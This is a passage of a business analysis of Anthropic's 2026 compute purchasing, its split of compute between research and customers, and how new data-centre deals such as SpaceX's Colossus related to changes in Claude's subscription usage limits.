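| Shortages also cost $1 in lost future business | $2.00 | $1.00 | 67% | 4.6x |
| Research gets 50 cents of value from each spare dollar | $1.00 | $0.50 | 67% | 4.6x |
| Both of these | $2.00 | $0.50 | 80% | 6.3x |
| Long contracts and debt triple the cost of excess | $1.00 | $3.00 | 25% | 1.8x |
| All three | $2.00 | $2.50 | 44% | 2.8x |
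| Anthropic can rent what it lacks for $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33% | 2.2x |

In the first row, the company should order enough capacity for about threefold growth, even though it considers tenfold growth possible. Ordering enough to be sure of covering tenfold growth would make sense only if unused capacity cost nothing.

Shortages can do lasting damage, which is a reason to order more capacity. A developer who hits a limit may switch to another tool and spend money there for years. In May, Gergely asked in *The Pulse* whether scarce capacity had led Anthropic to treat developers badly. For example, one subscriber to the $20 plan had lost access to Claude Code within days of signing up. Gergely also noted that Anthropic's capacity problems would benefit OpenAI.

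Amodei said on the podcast that when sales fall short, more of the data centre goes to research and the company trains stronger models. He also said that each extra dollar of research compute brings less benefit than the last, so research can make use of a small excess of compute but probably not a very large one.

Take-or-pay contracts, by contrast, favor ordering less. A company with a six-year contract may have to pay for unused machines for six years if demand never arrives, although it can recover some of the money if demand is only late or if it can rent the machines to someone else. The loss per unit also rises with the size of the mistake. A company can absorb the first billion dollars of excess, but the billion that makes it miss a debt payment may wipe out the owners' entire investment. The simple formula assigns the same loss to both billions, but Amodei's argument depends on the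 difference between them.

The starting assumption of two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute may be too low. It divides revenue by all compute, including compute used for training, while an extra machine could be used entirely to serve customers. In a simplified example on the podcast, Amodei described $50 billion of inference supporting $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio of three to one, the best order covers demand 67% of the time. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and had $16.3 billion of revenue. At that ratio of nearly seven to one, the best order covers demand 85% of the time.

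On those figures, Anthropic was probably too cautious, unless a large excess of capacity would have endangered the whole company. It might have done so in 2025, when Anthropic lost $7.7 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue, according to Parekh. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a much larger mistake, and bigger orders made sense under the same formula. It did order far more in 2026, but most of that capacity could not arrive by September.

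Anthropic could also rent at short notice, as in the table's last row. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says a company short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic rented compute from SpaceX and still limited usage. If a company can rent later, it makes sense to order less in advance, provided that somebody has machines to spare.

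Renting late was expensive. Anthropic told investors that the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the earlier ratio, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less in the third quarter. The premium for short notice may not account for all of that difference, because Anthropic may also have used more compute for research or received some before it had customers for it.

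Anthropic has since tried to make its orders easier to change. Under Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres, it secures buildings and power early but waits to commit to chips until it knows more about demand. Chips are the larger expense (about two thirds of the cost at the Monarch campus) and take only about half a year to arrive, so Anthropic can delay deciding on much of the spending.

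About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions or carry rights to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors notes that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. That figure also supports the reported price of the Lambda deal. Such conditions protect Anthropic from paying for buildings that never open, but they don't provide more capacity if demand exceeds what the completed buildings can supply.

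### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI made the opposite choice. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualized revenue was on course to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. He argued that having too little compute was both more likely and more harmful for OpenAI than having too much. In the model's terms, he thought *u* was larger than *o* and that demand would be high.

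OpenAI's planned spending was about 70 times its annual revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to at most $105 billion, or around eleven times Anthropic's annual revenue. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI's total included preliminary agreements that did not yet bind it to pay. Still, OpenAI had clearly planned earlier and on a much larger scale.

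Amodei said in February that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not really understand the risks they were taking. He did not name the companies, but The Decoder took him to mean OpenAI.

OpenAI's approach was expensive. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These figures come from an audited statement that reached the press, not from a public filing. Anthropic's $7.7 billion loss was far smaller in dollars but about as large in proportion to its revenue. The two losses were measured differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't show that caution had made Anthropic the healthier business by then.

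Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which may be a sign that it had ordered too little computing capacity. Amodei had said in February that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand", because a company with too few machines uses a larger share of them to serve paying customers and a smaller share for research.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's users had larger allowances, because neither company publishes its allowances in tokens. For part of 2026, Codex had no five-hour limit while Claude Code did, but OpenAI brought that limit back in late August, days before Anthropic announced its own cut. OpenAI may have had more capacity to spare for part of the year, but it still had to ration a flat-fee coding tool despite its bigger orders.

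### Why did growth slow just as the limits fell?

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. If demand was weakening, a compute shortage seems an odd reason to lower usage limits in September.

Slower growth doesn't end a shortage, though. Anthropic was already short of computing capacity in May, and by the third quarter it had to serve a business that was 50% larger. Its compute spending rose faster than revenue, but the machines it rented late cost more, so its physical capacity grew by less than its spending.

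The $5.0 billion of short-term compute is also good evidence that Anthropic expected to run short of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX earned almost exactly that amount in the same quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The first SpaceX contract dates from May, so part of the spending reflects what Anthropic feared then. But Anthropic kept signing deals with SpaceX until October, well after growth had slowed, and it would have had little reason to do so if its machines were idle.

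Scarce capacity may itself have reduced sales, if customers met slow service or limits and spent less. The lower Claude Code limits can't have been the cause, because they applied for only the last 17 days of the quarter and most revenue came from businesses outside the subscription limits. If the shortage did reduce sales, it was probably through API limits, outages or delays for large customers. Anthropic has not published how much business it turned away, if any.

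Competition is a second possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled that quarter against OpenAI and others. He attributes this to many people disliking Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the impressiveness of OpenAI's Astra, and problems that Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data caused for its Fable models. This is an informed commentator's judgement, not backed by sales data.

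Citing Anthropic's accounts, Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and thinks competitors' price cuts may be one cause. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown about 52%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown.

The number of large customers looks healthier. More than 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. But the count is based on a full year's spending, so a few bad months would barely change it.

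The case for a summer lull is weaker. Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage falls in the third quarter, and Anthropic warns that holidays can affect its run-rate revenue. But in 2025, revenue grew 76% in the third quarter and only about 48% in the fourth. Those figures show no seasonal dip, although one summer is too little evidence to be sure, particularly for a company changing this quickly.

Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about 14% in October, a rate that would amount to nearly fivefold growth over a year. This is evidence against Williams's suggestion that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation.

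The same figures suggest that growth was weakest late in the quarter. Third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year is about $68 billion, which reflects the pace in mid-August. The $71 billion run rate at the end of September mostly reflects the pace in mid-September. Revenue therefore grew around 5% in a month, a third of October's rate, although Anthropic calculates the two measures differently and the true gap may be smaller. A holiday lull should have been ending by mid-September.

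Weak models explain this pattern better than scarce compute does, because sales picked up in October, after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at lower prices on 22 September. Scarce compute could also explain it if some of the capacity from the later SpaceX deals became available that month. Both probably contributed, and a customer who left because Claude was slow and a rival's model was better would count as evidence for either explanation.

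## Who else was using Anthropic's compute?

Subscribers shared Anthropic's chips with four other groups: researchers building new models, businesses paying by the token, customers of the cloud companies that resell Claude, and Anthropic's own staff with their agents. Total capacity was nearly fixed in any one week because Anthropic had ordered most of it a year or more earlier. The weekly limit therefore depended on both how much capacity the company had and how it divided it. In the first half of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and roughly a quarter to serving customers.

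### How the first-half bill divides

Kahn gives $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development and $2.4 billion for serving customers, a total of $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the same prospectus lists $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure in the half-year. Anthropic can't have spent more on compute for research than it spent on compute in total, so the $9.7 billion must include something else.

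The $9.7 billion for research is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries and share awards. Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion. Subtracting $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving would leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and other costs, which is plausible. The $2.4 billion looks like the usual accounting line for the direct cost of what a company sells. It implies a margin of 85%, which matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

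Anthropic's figure of more than $2 of revenue per dollar of compute counts all compute, including research, and was true only of the second quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives $2.08 for that quarter and $1.72 for the third. The figure works out at about $1.40 for the first quarter and $1.80 for the first half of the year.

The best description of the split is in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion served customers. The $2.4 billion direct cost of sales would be 27% of that total. This share may be a little high, because the direct cost of sales can include things like payment fees, or too low, if Anthropic counts the compute for free accounts elsewhere.

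Kahn also reports that the cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, which makes it possible to estimate the earlier split:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3bn | $8.9bn | 3.8x |
| Serving customers | About $1.0bn | $2.4bn | 2.4x |
| Research and everything else | About $1.3bn | About $6.5bn | 5x |
| Share spent on serving customers | 44% | 27% | |

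An independent estimate for all of 2025 falls in between. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a chart based on Epoch AI data, shows $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference 40% of the two combined.

Customers' share of the spending therefore fell sharply in a year when revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic still served far more customers, and cheaper inference kept its costs from rising as quickly. It could have used more of those savings to give subscribers larger allowances, but most of the additional money went to research.

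In the third quarter, compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. At the first-half rate of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving the extra business would have cost $0.8 billion. The other $3.5 billion covered some mixture of research, the higher price of short-term compute and heavier use by subscribers whose fees stayed the same. No published figure shows how much went to each. The prospectus omits the number of tokens processed and the share of contracted capacity in use (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

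### The paying customers

Usage-based fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to Sacra. Companies also buy subscriptions for their staff, so this split doesn't exactly match the one between businesses and individuals.

Subscriptions were growing as fast as the rest of the business. Subtracting first-half subscription revenue from the nine-month total leaves about $3.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months and about 22% of that quarter's revenue. The subscribers whose use Anthropic was limiting paid it around $40 million a day.

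Each large account still mattered much more than each small one. The roughly 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so averaged about $230, roughly the price of a year on the cheapest plan. Losing one average large account would therefore cost as much revenue as losing more than 9,000 small ones. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue.

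More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can add Claude to their existing cloud bills. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it earns through each marketplace or what it pays each cloud company. If a cloud company sets aside its own chips to run Claude for its customers, Anthropic's compute bill may also leave out some of that work, and Anthropic might have no right to give those chips to subscribers.

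The cloud companies also have their own uses for the hardware. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports.

### Why subscribers were the easiest group to limit

Anthropic has a strong reason to keep its business customers supplied with compute, because many of them can leave with little notice. A software company whose product slows down because of Claude can switch to another model within days. Some customers have committed to minimum spending, but Anthropic earns that money only by providing the service. The amount under contract grew by $3 billion in the third quarter, to $13.8 billion, according to Sacra.

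Subscribers had a weaker claim to compute because Anthropic had not promised them a set number of tokens and could change all their allowances on the same day without negotiating.

Money pointed the same way. Suppose one hour on a group of chips produces work that would cost $100 at API prices:

| Use of the hour | What it adds to revenue now | Can the work wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer at full price | $100 | Rarely, if people are using the customer's product |
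| Business customer's batch work | $50 | Yes, the discount is for waiting |
| Customer of a cloud marketplace | $100, less the cloud company's share | Rarely |
| Subscriber within the limits | Nothing beyond the monthly fee | Sometimes, for example overnight jobs |
| Subscriber buying extra usage | $100 | The subscriber decides |
| Research | Nothing | Usually, but new models arrive later |

When chips are short, giving a subscriber another hour within the plan can mean turning away $100 of business. A subscriber who reaches a limit either stops, which frees the hour, or pays extra for it. Limiting a business customer, by contrast, loses revenue immediately.

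Business customers were also Anthropic's main source of new revenue. By September, those who had been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, judging by the net revenue retention of roughly 900% that Rijo quotes from the prospectus. Limiting their use would have held back that growth just before the company offered shares to the public.

The table leaves out revenue that a subscriber may bring in later. According to Sacra, developers start with a subscription's allowance, come to depend on the tool, and then buy more or persuade their employers to. Some of the people who reached their limit in September may have been choosing software for a whole company. Anthropic can measure the computing time it saves by limiting subscribers much more easily than the contracts it misses, so it would tend to underestimate the revenue it loses.

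### Anthropic's own use of Claude

Anthropic's staff use the same models, and Claude increasingly does research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact level.

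In the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic attributed about 12% of its research compute to AI-driven research and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took between half and three quarters of all compute, AI-driven research used 6% to 9% of the company's total. That week may not be typical, and the share had probably risen by September if compute use grew with the amount of work Claude was leading.

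Agents that help with research can also increase the demand for compute from everyone around them. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. If Claude lets a team write twice as many experiments, the team needs more chips to run them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

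(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling the labour, whether human or AI, raises the value of one more unit of compute by about 46% (a factor of 2^0.55). So the better Claude became at research, the more Anthropic stood to lose by moving chips from research to subscribers. The exponents are assumptions taken from an earlier model by Ryan Greenblatt, but more labour makes compute more valuable in any model in which ideas and experiments depend on each other.

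### How far chips can move between research and customers

Most of the chips can do either job, and Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across different cloud companies. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors this software took years of investment.

Training and inference use chips differently, though. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must all finish one step before any can start the next, so removing a few may stop the rest until engineers rearrange the job. Inference runs on many small groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Breaking up a training cluster to serve customers is fairly easy. Turning inference chips into a training cluster is harder, because they have to be in one place and joined by a very fast network, so a company can't use spare machines scattered over several countries.

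Changing over also takes time, because engineers have to save the state of the training run, load the finished model onto the chips, test it, and later reverse the process. Some customers' contracts or security rules restrict where their data may go, which excludes certain sites.

Not all research has these problems. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program grades its answers. Generating those answers is inference, so the chips doing it could serve customers with few changes. Small experiments are also easy to postpone.

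Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said in April that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. So the easiest improvement, using chips for customers during the day and for training at night, was at least partly in place well before September.

Going further would have slowed training. If a run that needs 60 days stopped for ten hours every weekday, it would lose 50 of the 168 hours in each week and take about 85 days, not counting changeover time. Few companies would accept that delay for their next leading model. But Anthropic would not have needed to go that far to keep the summer limits.

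### How much research would the higher limit have cost?

Final training runs used a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than outsiders tend to assume. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

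An H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Amazon's Project Rainier, which was equivalent to about 690,000 H100s in March 2026, could in principle have performed them in a little over four days. Ten training runs of that size would have taken only about six weeks there.

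Most research compute therefore went to other things, such as experiments, generating training data and runs that never became products. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs also took a small share of research compute at other companies, about 12% at the Chinese developer MiniMax (excluding its video models) and a similar share at OpenAI. Anthropic could have postponed some of its less promising experiments without interrupting the training of a new model.

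As a rough estimate, suppose subscribers used half of the compute that served customers. That is more than their share of revenue, because a flat fee buys more work per dollar. It would be about 13% of Anthropic's total compute. Raising the weekly limit from 125 back to 150 would let people who always reach it do 20% more, and nobody else would use more.

| Assumption | Extra compute, as share of the total | As share of research compute | Slower progress, by Tadepalli's formula |
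|---|---|---|---|
| Half of subscribers' use comes from people at the limit | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1% |
| All of it does | 2.7% | 4.5% | 2% |

The table assumes that research used 60% of compute, the estimated share for 2025. On these figures, keeping the summer limit would have delayed three months of research by one or two days. The second row overstates the delay, because many subscribers never reached the limit and some of their use was ordinary chat, which the change did not affect.

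The additional use could have required more compute than the table shows, for two reasons. If it all fell within working hours, Anthropic would have needed about three times as many chips during those hours, though they could have gone back to research at night. The split between research and customers also dates from the first half of the year. If serving customers had grown to half of all compute by September, the figures in the table would nearly double.

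They would still be small, which is the best argument that Anthropic could have served its subscribers by delaying research. It had already kept the higher limit for four months, during what was probably the same shortage.

The first argument for protecting research is competition. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI that improves itself is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors without it. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in capability, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Research also benefits subscribers. A discovery that cut the compute needed for inference by 10% would free about 2.7% of Anthropic's compute every month, as much as the more expensive row in the table.

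That argument defends research that makes Claude cheaper to run or good enough to keep its customers. It is less convincing as a defence of every experiment. Anthropic had five times as much money for research and other uses as a year before, so it must have been running some experiments that could wait a week.

A stronger objection is that Anthropic was setting a permanent limit. Anthropic could easily have lent subscribers 2% of its research compute for a month, but usage was growing quickly, and each new subscriber on the higher allowance would have increased the amount needed. Other customers could have made equally modest requests. Anthropic said it had chosen a level it could sustain, which suggests that it was planning for future growth as well as for the week of 14 September.

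Anthropic had also been calling for slower AI development. In its September post, it said it would probably divide its compute differently if AI companies coordinated on slowing down, as Amodei had urged. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and Anthropic did not say in the post that subscribers would get any of the chips an agreement might free up.

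## Did the limits loosen when new capacity arrived?

The clearest loosening of the limits in 2026 came on 6 May, when Anthropic announced that it was renting a data centre already full of working chips. That timing is consistent with a shortage of machines. If a shortage is why Anthropic limits Claude, the limits should tighten when demand outgrows running capacity and loosen when more machines start running, but they should not change when Anthropic signs a contract for a building that opens in 2027.

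| Date in 2026 | Change to limits | Capacity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Session allowances run out faster in peak hours | Demand ahead of servers |
| 6 May | Five-hour limits doubled, peak-hour rule dropped, API limits raised | Colossus 1 due within the month |
| 13 May | Weekly limit up 50% for a limited time | SpaceX capacity still building up |
| July | Fable 5 restricted within plans | SpaceX contract at its full monthly price |
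| 14 September | Weekly limit down 17% | Nscale and Lambda signed but not running |
| 30 October | Five-hour limit removed for verified $200 accounts | Further SpaceX deals signed by October |
| 9 November | One-time resets for Fable models | Microsoft contract period begins that month |

Contracts that brought no early capacity did not loosen the limits. Anthropic announced large agreements with Microsoft and Fluidstack in November 2025 and tightened its limits four months later. It signed with Nscale and Lambda in August 2026 and tightened them again in September. A shortage of computing capacity explains what happened in July and the autumn less well.

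### Peak hours in March

In late March, Anthropic told free, Pro and Max users that they would use up their five-hour allowance faster during peak hours. It blamed growing demand and did not change the weekly limits, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, estimated that about 7% of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, especially on Pro. He advised them to move heavy background jobs to off-peak hours.

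Days earlier, Anthropic had tried to achieve the same thing by rewarding off-peak use. For a limited time, it doubled the allowance for anyone using Claude outside the hours of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Those hours are 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and overlap with the European afternoon, so people on both continents are at work.

Both measures suggest that Anthropic was short of machines at particular times of day. Subscribers could still use as much over the week as before, and Anthropic gained only if they moved work to other hours or dropped it. A company that mainly wanted to charge more would have had little reason to exempt nights and weekends.

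The AI Economy attributes the surge to causes including new products, Super Bowl advertisements and a wave of sign-ups after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year. Anthropic's products were available less of the time because server capacity had not kept pace. Axios wrote on 2 April that paying customers faced outages as well as usage limits.

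Uptime is in one way better evidence than the limits, because Anthropic doesn't choose its outages as it does its limits. But neither report gives a percentage, and software faults cause outages too. In May, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) listed measurable reliability gains as something to watch over the following 12 to 18 months. Without monthly uptime figures from before and after the SpaceX deal, nobody can tell whether the new chips made Claude more reliable or whether customers immediately used all the added capacity.

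### Colossus 1 and the May increases

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. It expected to gain more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, dropped the tool's peak-hour restriction for Pro and Max, and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models.

Anthropic said the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals had made the higher limits possible, and that the new capacity would go directly to improving service for Pro and Max subscribers. Amodei told the company's developer conference that the SpaceX deal was intended to raise those subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that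 Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference.

Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Gergely thought SpaceX might have had idle machines, since it gave up so much of its capacity.

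Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity Colossus 1 added. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on compute (the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure). At Nscale's price per megawatt-year, that would have rented around 820 MW, so Colossus 1's 300 MW would have increased capacity by 37%. The increase would have been 22% if Anthropic was paying $10 million per megawatt-year, and 45% at $20 million. One deal of this size could plausibly provide enough capacity to loosen several limits at once.

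The new capacity could not support looser limits for long. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, and if the need for compute had grown as quickly, customers would have used up a 37% increase in capacity in about a month. Compute spending grew 67%, and at that rate the increase would have lasted a little under two months. Either way, Anthropic could have been short of compute again by early July, unless it also received a good deal of capacity from Colossus 2.

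The order of events in May doesn't quite fit the shortage explanation. Anthropic raised the limits at once, but SpaceX was to build up the capacity through May and June, at a reduced fee. For some weeks, Anthropic must have either served the extra use with other machines, perhaps ones it had been using for research, or accepted slower service. Because the signing and the first deliveries came so close together, we can't separate their effects on the limits. The contracts with Microsoft, Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda are a better test, since Anthropic signed all four long before they could supply much.

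The contract may also explain why Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit permanently but put an end date on the weekly increase. A permanently higher weekly limit would have depended partly on chips that SpaceX, a competitor, could take back with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

### What the SpaceX capacity cost

On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed the price in its filing to sell shares to the public. The $1.25 billion a month covers capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calls this an expanded deal, since the announcement two weeks earlier had covered only Colossus.

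The price per megawatt depends on how the capacity is split between the two sites, which the filing doesn't disclose. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* confirms that Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is known only within limits. Gergely estimated in May that Colossus 1 made up about 45% of SpaceX's running capacity, which would put Colossus 2 at roughly 370 MW. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* puts the two sites together at more than 1 GW, or about 700 MW for Colossus 2.

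| Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 | Total capacity | Price per megawatt-year | Compared with Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 MW | $50 million | 3.1x |
| Half of 370 MW | 485 MW | $31 million | 1.9x |
| Half of 700 MW | 650 MW | $23 million | 1.4x |
| All of 370 MW | 670 MW | $22 million | 1.4x |
| All of 700 MW | 1,000 MW | $15 million | 0.9x |

Anthropic would need to get 920 MW from SpaceX, including 620 MW from Colossus 2, to pay no more than Nscale's rate of $16.3 million per megawatt. That 620 MW is more than Colossus 2's entire capacity on the lower estimate and almost 90% of it on the higher one. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model there, so it can't have handed over nearly all of the site. So Anthropic almost certainly paid SpaceX more per megawatt than it will pay Nscale or Lambda, and a reasonable guess is 1.4 to 2 times as much.

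If the money bought only the 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, each cost about $68,000 a year, a third more than the $51,000 Anthropic will pay for each GPU from Nscale. The gap is smaller per chip than per unit of power because Nscale's newer chips each use over twice as much power. They also do much more work, so the price per chip makes SpaceX look cheaper than it was.

For the higher price, Anthropic got capacity sooner and could leave with 90 days' notice. It therefore risked about $3.75 billion at a time, compared with up to $44.6 billion over six years at Nscale. That flexibility may have been valuable to a company that had just misjudged its own growth. SpaceX also had reason to make a deal, since its AI business had an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive.

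### Fable 5 in July

Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful model, in June. Within days, the US government restricted exports of it on national security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew it for reasons unrelated to capacity. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the model came back on 1 July with a new safety filter and a cap that let subscribers use only half of their usage limit on it.

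Anthropic chose the next restriction itself. It planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and charge for each use from midnight on 8 July (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). Subscribers objected, and hours before the deadline Anthropic let them keep the model until 12 July (Sharma, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*). More extensions followed.

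Under the terms settled by 20 July, Max subscribers and Team users with Premium seats could use Fable 5 for half of their allowance. Pro subscribers and users with Standard seats had to buy usage credits, though they received a one-time credit of $100. Sood (2026) reports in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that Anthropic attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand.

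High demand for a large model would strain Anthropic's capacity even if every subscriber stayed within the weekly limit. Most people use less than their full allowance, so they can switch to a model that needs more compute per token and do the same work without reaching the limit. A separate cap on Fable 5 restricts that use directly. The cap is also consistent with the estimate above that growth could have absorbed the chips from Colossus 1 by early July.

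New capacity explains the reversal on 8 July less well. Anthropic moved the deadline because of complaints. No new data centre opened that night, so it must have had enough machines to keep serving the model, perhaps by accepting slower responses or delaying research. In the same month, Anthropic extended the higher weekly limit for Claude Code, which it is unlikely to have done if it had been short of compute for every model.

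The final terms also stayed in force for more than four months while capacity grew, which a temporary shortage can't easily explain. At the end of November, Max subscribers could still spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable, while Pro subscribers had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. Anthropic may have decided that a $20 plan doesn't cover the cost of its largest model, or that Fable gives people a good reason to buy a $100 plan.

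### The September cut came while capacity was growing

The load had grown again by September, and Anthropic had warned on 18 August that capacity might be tight. But when the weekly limit fell, Anthropic had more compute than ever, some of it probably new that quarter. It apparently paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, including $3.75 billion under the contract announced in May. The remaining $1.25 billion or so probably paid for capacity from later deals that had already started running. At $22 million to $31 million per megawatt-year, that amount would have rented 160 to 230 MW for the quarter.

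This is consistent with the shortage explanation, which depends on the balance between capacity and demand. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, while a couple of hundred megawatts would have added less than a tenth to the September total. But it does show that a new data centre doesn't always bring higher limits. Anthropic can use new capacity for subscribers, other customers or research, and in May it had publicly promised the chips to subscribers.

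### Changes from October to December

In its next change, on 30 October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts on Ultra, its new name for the $200-a-month Max 20x plan. It also renamed the $100-a-month Max 5x plan Max. Both prices stayed the same, and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that neither plan's weekly allowance changed. Pro and Max subscribers kept both the five-hour and weekly limits.

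The change lets an Ultra subscriber use a week's allowance as fast as the agent can work, even on weekday mornings, when Anthropic had restricted use in March. Anthropic would be unlikely to allow this if its machines were full at those hours, so it probably had more spare capacity at busy times by late October than in spring. It may also have calculated that Ultra has too few subscribers to matter much.

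The verification requirement suggests that the old five-hour limit also served to discourage people from reselling access. Anthropic checks an account's payment history and other signs of fraud before lifting the limit, and confirming a phone number isn't enough, according to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026). The limit makes resale less profitable, so Anthropic could safely drop it for customers it trusted, even without new chips.

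On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and gave existing subscribers "resets". Its *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* gives the example of a subscriber who has used 50% of the weekly limit on Fable and 30% on other models. A reset lowers the total from 80% to 30%. Max and Ultra subscribers received one, two or three resets, depending on how long they had been paying. Pro subscribers received one, and could use Fable for a week without buying credits.

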